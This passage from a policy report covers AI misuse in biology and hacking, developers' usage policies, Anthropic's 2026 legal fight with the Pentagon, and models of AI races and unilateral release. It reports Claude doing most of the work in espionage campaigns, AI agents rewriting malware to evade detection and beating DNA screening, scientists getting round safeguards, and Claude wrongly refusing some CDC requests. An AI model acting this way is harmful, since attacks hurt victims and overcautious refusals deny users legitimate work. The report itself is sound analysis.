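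AI helps much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. On a virology test that Hindustan Times describes, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices seem to have left much of the models' ability unused. Novices' poor use of AI will protect us less as AI agents carry out longer tasks without a novice directing each step. Leading agents already match or exceed experts on the multi-step tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology and software.

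Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds are different from probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

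Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This may conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues, or AISI may have given its novices more help or different tasks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. A trial of people with some training would be just as useful, since a scientist from a related field, like Aum's virologist, may gain more from AI than a beginner who can't recognise a wrong answer.

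### Anthropic's biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Work | What Claude contributed | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus at a military institute | The safeguards blocked the original requests; Claude later edited research documents | Whether the military wanted a weapon or a defence |
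| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Data analysis and study design, from weaker models | Whether the work would do more for disease surveillance or for an attacker |
| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade immunity | A complete draft in about an hour | Whether anyone would use the findings to strengthen a virus |
| Catalogue and redesign of animal venoms | Software and analysis | Whether the programme would produce only medicines |
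| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Research help and progress reports | Why the researcher wanted the reports to be vague |

Filters limited the help in the first two cases. The bird flu researcher had to rely on models that Anthropic considered incapable of expert biology. Work in the other three cases went ahead largely unhindered because the company had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. These users were trained scientists, and the subjects they studied also had medical uses.

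Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein of Anthropic was more cautious, telling Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. Klein's account fits the published evidence better. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

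These cases are weak evidence about terrorists, because the scientists had laboratories, funding and colleagues, and at least four of the five projects had links to a state. They are better evidence that governments' scientists want American models enough to evade restrictions on them.

### Weapons thresholds

Developers test whether new models have reached certain thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to help novices recreate known weapons, and a higher one is the ability to help sophisticated users do dangerous research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because of concern that their models might help novices.

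Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wider range of biology questions on the newest ones. These changes don't show that the models can help build a new weapon. The tests have become too easy to prove that the models are safe, and proving that they are dangerous would require experiments that nobody should carry out. A company in this position has to act under uncertainty, with commercial reasons to set the threshold high and reputational reasons to appear careful.

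### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence must turn a computer file into physical DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They can refuse a suspicious order even if the customer used an AI model whose safeguards had been removed.

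Aum's history suggests that such checks can deter people. Bleek reports that the cult avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because the police might have traced the purchase, so it had to use worse sources. In 2019 Bostrom proposed that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a machine to make it at home. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations.

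Screening protects little if a customer can take a refused order to a less careful company. It also doesn't stop an attacker who collects a pathogen from nature or steals one from a laboratory. And AI may weaken screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert in tests of evading it, so DNA companies will need to test their systems against current models.

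### Hacking with AI

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and a hacker can retry a failed one within minutes. AI can also do far more of the work than it can for a biological weapon, because every step takes place on a computer. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

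By September 2026, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals. The most capable attacker was a Russian operation whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, reached travelling officials through hotel internet connections, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

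AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the Russian group's malicious software and rewrote it if so. Security companies normally slow attackers by recognising their tools, which forces them to replace those tools. If software can replace the tools, the attackers lose much less time, an advantage that Anthropic says holds "at least in theory".

Small criminal groups have benefited too. Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, used Claude. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same campaign, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic concludes that people without advanced skills can now carry out sophisticated attacks.

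A controlled trial found a much smaller effect. AISI commissioned RAND to compare people with and without AI on simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who used models from 2025. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

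Participants in RAND's trial received set tasks, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused. The criminals in Anthropic's cases chose their own victims and could spend weeks on them, and Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. The trial is a better guide to what an average beginner could do in 2025, while the cases show what a persistent criminal could do in 2026.

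AISI also tests models without a human partner, using exercises that range from single problems to a simulated network, or cyber range. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed half, and one had completed tasks that usually require ten years of experience. The length of task that models could handle was doubling at least every eight months. These figures stop at October 2025, and models have improved since. But success in these exercises does not guarantee success against a well-guarded company, because a set exercise has a solution and usually has no defender trying to remove the attacker.

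### Why states still lead

Besides breaking in, the Russian operators had to know which officials and drone makers mattered, combine information from several thefts, and work out how a stolen drone vision system functioned, which took days. A state can pay people to do this for years, protect them from arrest, and have its intelligence officers use what they steal. Small groups have become good at stealing data for ransom, which requires less knowledge of the victim.

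Serious physical damage is harder to cause. An attacker who wants to shut down a power station must understand its particular equipment and get past operators who can intervene by hand. One of the criminal groups claimed that it could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, but Anthropic's report describes no blackout or deaths. Criminals also have a reason to keep their victims in business, since a ruined company can't pay, but a terrorist group with the same skills would not have that restraint.

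Better open-weight models would do most to help small groups catch up, because no provider can cut off their users. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best hosted ones. Free software already coordinates AI agents through each stage of an attack. Criminals can also use hosted models with stolen access keys and leave the owner to pay, as some ShinyHunters affiliates did for about three weeks. A small group would still have to choose its targets and understand their equipment, but future models could help with that too.

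### What defenders gain

The same models can also help the people who write and run software find flaws in it. These defenders have some advantages. A company can examine its own code before releasing it, while an outsider may see only the finished product. A single repair can protect every customer who installs it. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos, for example, can look for flaws before attackers have a model of similar ability.

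The weak point in cyber defense is the installation of repairs. Suppose AI cuts the time to find a flaw from 60 days to one for both attackers and defenders, and the software's developer issues a repair the next day. A hospital that takes 30 days to install the repair remains exposed during that time, and attackers can study the repair to learn what was wrong. Large technology companies, which update their systems automatically, may therefore become safer while hospitals, small towns and factories with old machines become easier targets. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep repairing known flaws and to expect more persistent attackers.

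Defence takes longer in biology. AI can help scientists identify a new pathogen and design a vaccine, but people must still test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. Even if such research halved the time needed to produce a vaccine, a contagious virus could spread for months before most people were vaccinated.

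## What AI developers refuse to allow

Most customers who lost their accounts in the cases above had broken an AI company's own rules. Companies publish these rules as usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up. They also negotiate separate contracts with governments and train their models to refuse some requests. The three don't always match. A company may ban a use in its public policy, permit it in a government contract, and sell a model that will do it for anyone who asks.

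### Rules, contracts and refusals

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually precise account of how these limits fit together. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote it in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. According to the order, the ordinary version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and holds customers to its usage policy.

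Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies that the Pentagon began using in March 2025, has much less of the second layer. Its monitoring software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

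If a military analyst asked Claude Gov to reconstruct the movements of a million Americans from location data that the government bought from a broker, the request would violate the contract. The model might refuse because of its training, but if it complied, nobody at Anthropic would see the request, and the company would have to learn about it from a leak or from the customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was therefore about a promise that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

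A model can also do what its developer forbids. In October 2026 Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software. The next month, the American testing firm Vals AI showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%. No automated filter blocked any of the responses.

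Marking a tank in a picture isn't always misuse, since a journalist or a war crimes investigator might want the same help. The results of a second test are harder to excuse. Vals used satellite photographs of Minab, Iran, where a strike in February 2026 reportedly killed more than 150 people and a school stands next to a military compound. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* notes that the test doesn't show that any of these models contributed to the real strike. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was already building more safeguards. The results embarrass the company but also support its claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

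### The published policies

Companies revise their policies often, so the table gives the date of each version. It covers rules for the general public, which a government contract may override.

| Developer and version | Weapons | Surveillance | Military customers | Excluded countries | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No developing, buying or using weapons | No face databases without consent; no live biometric identification by police in public | National security uses need its approval | Any not on its list, including China and Russia | Yes, with approval |
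| Anthropic, November 2026 | No weapons, parts, guidance software or arming of drones | No tracking without consent; no surveillance tools | By contract | Unsupported regions such as China, and companies controlled from them | Yes, by contract |
| Google, December 2024 | No help with terrorism or illegal goods; no separate rule on weapons | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No general ban | Developer service unavailable in China and Russia, among others | May allow uses whose public benefit outweighs the harm |
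| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | No weapons development | No collecting of sensitive personal data without a legal right | Military use and espionage banned | Firms based in the EU, for models that handle images | Yes, for the United States and some allies |
| xAI, 2025 | No weapons of mass destruction | General privacy rule | Sells a government version | Those under US sanctions | By contract |
| DeepSeek, R1 licence, January 2025 | None | None | None | None | None needed |

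DeepSeek's row describes its downloadable model. The licence for its earlier models banned all military use, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose. Meta also distributes Llama as a download, so it can prohibit espionage but can't monitor for it.

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed, partly because the company rewrote them after the cases described earlier. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules and that they draw on misuse the company found over the past year. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the weapons rule now names guidance and control software, which is what the engineers in Yemen wanted. Customers also may not use Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate,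 as the Chinese police student did. The update relaxed one rule by dropping the blanket ban on tailoring political messages to individual voters, though deceptive targeting remains forbidden.

The exceptions are harder to evaluate. According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. The clause doesn't define which governments qualify or require anyone outside the company to review the decision. OpenAI has similar discretion through its approval process.

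### How the limits moved

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The company then replaced its list of banned uses with a broader rule against harming people, which kept weapons as an example but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted to permit national security work that fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to secure software. The change mattered even though the ban on weapons remained, because most military work, such as logistics and intelligence analysis, does not directly involve weapons.

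Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama but in November 2024 made an exception for American defence and security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an old version of the model for military use, which Meta said it had not authorised. The licence had not stopped them, though it had kept law-abiding American contractors from using Llama for military work. Meta extended the exception to several allied countries in 2025.

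In February 2025 Google deleted from its AI principles a list of applications it had pledged not to pursue. The list, which was separate from Google's rules for customers, included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had published it in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it can now decide case by case whether to pursue the applications it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

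In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its rules on who may buy Claude, but not on what buyers may do with it. It already refused to serve customers in China, and it now also excluded companies more than half owned by entities in regions it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use distillation to advance their own models. The rule is crude, because it excludes a harmless Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore but not a police contractor in a country that Anthropic serves, and it would not have affected the consultant in Mali.

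### Gulf investors

Companies that turn away customers from authoritarian states may still accept investment from those states. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Gulf funds also invested in xAI. In July 2025, *Wired* published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September, and MGX joined another in February 2026.

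Amodei argued that frontier models cost so much that a company without Gulf money would fall behind competitors who took it. He also said that accepting investment was different from building large data centres in the Gulf, because a government could seize computers on its own territory but could do little with a small shareholding. Supporters of the data centres reply that the Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese technology, and the United States would have no influence over how it was used.

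The main worry is that a company that expects to need more money next year has a reason not to offend a state fund that invests in it, as Amodei acknowledged. The fund would have little formal control, since $1 billion would buy only about 0.26% of a company worth $380 billion, Anthropic's valuation in the February round. Seven months after MGX invested, Anthropic published its findings on the influence operation linked to Emirati officials, which suggests that this pressure has limits. But outsiders would not know about a report that the company had decided not to publish. Anthropic may also need state funds less in future, since it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

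### What Chinese law requires

In China, the state sets many of the limits. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. If it finds users breaking the law, it must act against them and report to the authorities.

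A technical standard from 2024 requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail, so developers have to teach their models to distinguish approved answers from forbidden ones.

These rules restrict terrorists and the government's critics but do little to restrict the government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends, and Chinese companies sometimes quietly resist officials, but none could publicly refuse its country's defence ministry and then sue it, as Anthropic did in 2026. The 2023 rules also exempt products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer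 may follow the rules for its chatbot in China but not for weights that foreigners download.

### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic was therefore a willing military supplier. Its restrictions were already in force when it obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

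That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei gave practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic didn't think Claude could operate lethal weapons reliably without human control, and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. American agencies can often buy data that they would need a warrant to collect, and a model could use it to build a file on everyone, which a promise to obey the law would not prevent. Anthropic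 also said that removing the two limits would contradict its founding purpose, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats as a danger a company that the second treats as indispensable.

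Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

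### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's central argument was that a supplier should not have the authority to forbid lawful military operations. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier had that authority, part of the country's defence policy would depend on the opinions of a private company, and another company might have worse opinions. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but claimed the right to decide what it sells.

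Michael added operational reasons. In a memo of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He also objected to the company having an "approval role". By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Another concern was that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

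The government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude after Anthropic showed in the lawsuit that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. But the Pentagon had a better argument about training. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, quotes government lawyers who said that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. A commander can't inspect a model's weights to find out whether it will refuse an order next month. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

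Michael also pointed out that the department's suppliers include weapons makers. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Under those terms, a missile company that relied on Claude might be unable to do its job.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that it could. They are weaker reasons for Hegseth's order that contractors stop buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military. If a defence company uses Claude only for payroll, the model's refusal to aim missiles can't endanger an operation.

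### Two courts

The government had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

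Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation didn't meet the terms of the law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. It counted against the government that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing the use of its Mythos model across several agencies. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers freely.

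On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person", hostile or not, will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to Claude afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable to fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, like the first, required malicious intent.

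The different wording explains how both rulings can stand, but the courts also disagreed about what happened. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection and blamed the failed contract talks. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since it would have lapsed if Anthropic had signed, whatever the company had said in public. But there is also evidence for Lin's view. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk increased when the company became more "hostile" in the press, which has no obvious bearing on whether its software works.

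In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the appeals court's reasoning extends. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refused to send employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. If so, the government could use the law against almost any contractor that insisted on its own terms.

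On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the California case, Lin's permanent injunction remained in force in October, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no known further action there.

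In practice, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to finishing its move to other models. In November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

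### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and says it kept limits much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's principles of July 2026, in which the company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

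Differences in wording help explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but punished Anthropic. The contract extract that OpenAI published when it made the deal lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and restricts their use in autonomous weapons where law or department policy already requires human control. Anthropic wanted a ban that didn't depend on the department's policy. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken it, and that it keeps control of its own safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor on the day he lost the customer. Outsiders can't settle the argument without seeing the full contract.

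Even less is public about the others. Press reports in February 2026 said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. In September The Intercept had one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks and was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

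### Which limits a company can withdraw

The American companies agree most about banning uses for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, where no legitimate customer wants an exception. They disagree about conventional weapons, surveillance and military use, where the customers are governments. Even the bans on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction can be limited to hosted models, as with DeepSeek, whose licence for R1 does not include them.

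| Kind of limit | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company alone | The whole text |
| Government contract | Both parties together | Usually little, unless someone sues or leaks it |
| Training and filters | The company, with each new model or filter | Only what tests reveal |
| Licence for downloaded weights | The company, but in practice only for later models | The whole text |

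Usage policies are the easiest limits to read, but they are also among the easiest to withdraw. OpenAI, Meta and Google all relaxed their military limits without needing anyone's permission, and Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. A contract is more stable because one side can't rewrite it alone, but the Pentagon showed that a customer can demand new terms and punish a developer that refuses.

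Changes in a model's behaviour may go unnoticed. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.5 marked a target in 6% of its responses to satellite images in Vals' test, and Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, did so in 92%. Over the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. xAI's published weapons rule is much narrower than Anthropic's, so a customer who read only the two policies would have expected the opposite.

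## Why one developer's limits do not bind the others

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the Pentagon could still get frontier models from other developers. A developer's limits apply only to its own models, so its competitors can profit from its caution. Their success gives the developer a reason to be less cautious.

### Refused customers go elsewhere

A refusal prevents only the harm that the customer can't do with the next best supplier. Anthropic's test of how well models locate photographs gives a rough idea of how much harm that might be. Suppose Anthropic turns away a secret police force that has one photograph of each of 10,000 dissidents. At the success rates in that test, the police would locate about 1,670 of them to within 1 km with the open-weight model Kimi K3, instead of 2,370 with Claude Mythos Preview. The refusal would protect about 700 people, which is well worth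 doing, but the other 1,670 would be no safer, and the number protected would shrink as open-weight models improved.

Switching suppliers also takes time, as the Pentagon's months-long move away from Claude showed. A developer with a clear lead therefore has some bargaining power, but loses it when a competitor catches up.

A refused customer may also move to tools that no provider monitors. Anthropic could see what the consultant in Mali was building only while he used Claude, and no provider can see what the intelligence service does with his platform now. This loss of visibility is a real drawback of closing his account, though a poor reason to keep serving him.

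### Racing to the precipice

Competition also affects how careful developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

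A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the average gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an average loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they keep complete safety.

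With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams it is zero. The gain from cutting a corner is the same in both cases, but a team with four rivals is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose. The formulas for better-informed teams give these chances of disaster, again with e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
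|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance without cutting corners, and a leader who sees a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. In the model, ignorance is always safest, but when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only its own capability.

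Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes a strong team more likely to win, and strong teams don't need to take risks. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Lower enmity always helps. If the five ignorant teams in the table had an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, their chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects or agreed aims.

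The disaster in this model harms every team, including the one that caused it, but misuse usually harms people other than the developer. A developer whose customer persecutes a minority loses much less than the minority does, so developers may be more tempted to skimp on safeguards than the model implies. On the other hand, real companies do not race to a single finishing line, and they can lose customers and staff after a scandal.

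AI developers today are closest to the last row of the table, because they publish test scores with almost every release. That doesn't mean they should keep everything secret. The model covers knowledge of capability but not of rivals' safeguards, which developers would need to trust each other enough to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder that trust.

### The unilateralist's curse

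Removing the competition would not solve the whole problem. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism. They published it with good intentions, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and they needed nobody's agreement to do so.

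Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose N developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has a probability p of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial. If their errors are independent, all N judge correctly with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance that at least one releases a model is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

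With p = 5% and N = 10, the chance of a harmful release is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, even though each developer is right 95% of the time. To bring the group's risk down to 5%, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

Real developers' errors are correlated because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and often use the same tests. Suppose a flawed shared test misleads all ten developers in 2% of cases, and independent mistakes bring each one's total error rate to 5%. The chance that at least one makes a harmful release is then about 28%, compared with 40% if all their errors were independent and 5% if all were shared.

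Once one developer releases a capability that others have withheld, the others may decide that their own restraint no longer achieves anything and release it too. A single reckless developer can also add more risk than all the others combined. If that developer has a 50% chance of releasing the capability, the overall chance of release is at least 50%, however careful the rest are.

The same arithmetic applies when a plan works only if everyone takes part. If ten developers could together refuse to sell a dangerous capability, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the agreement harmful, there is a 40% chance that at least one stays out and spoils it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the UN Security Council.

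They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. A developer could discuss the evidence with the others, or follow a majority vote or an existing law. It could also reason that if it is the only one in favour, it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one of their examples, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should act only on an estimate above 1, which is as large as a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse afflicts only agents who ignore it.

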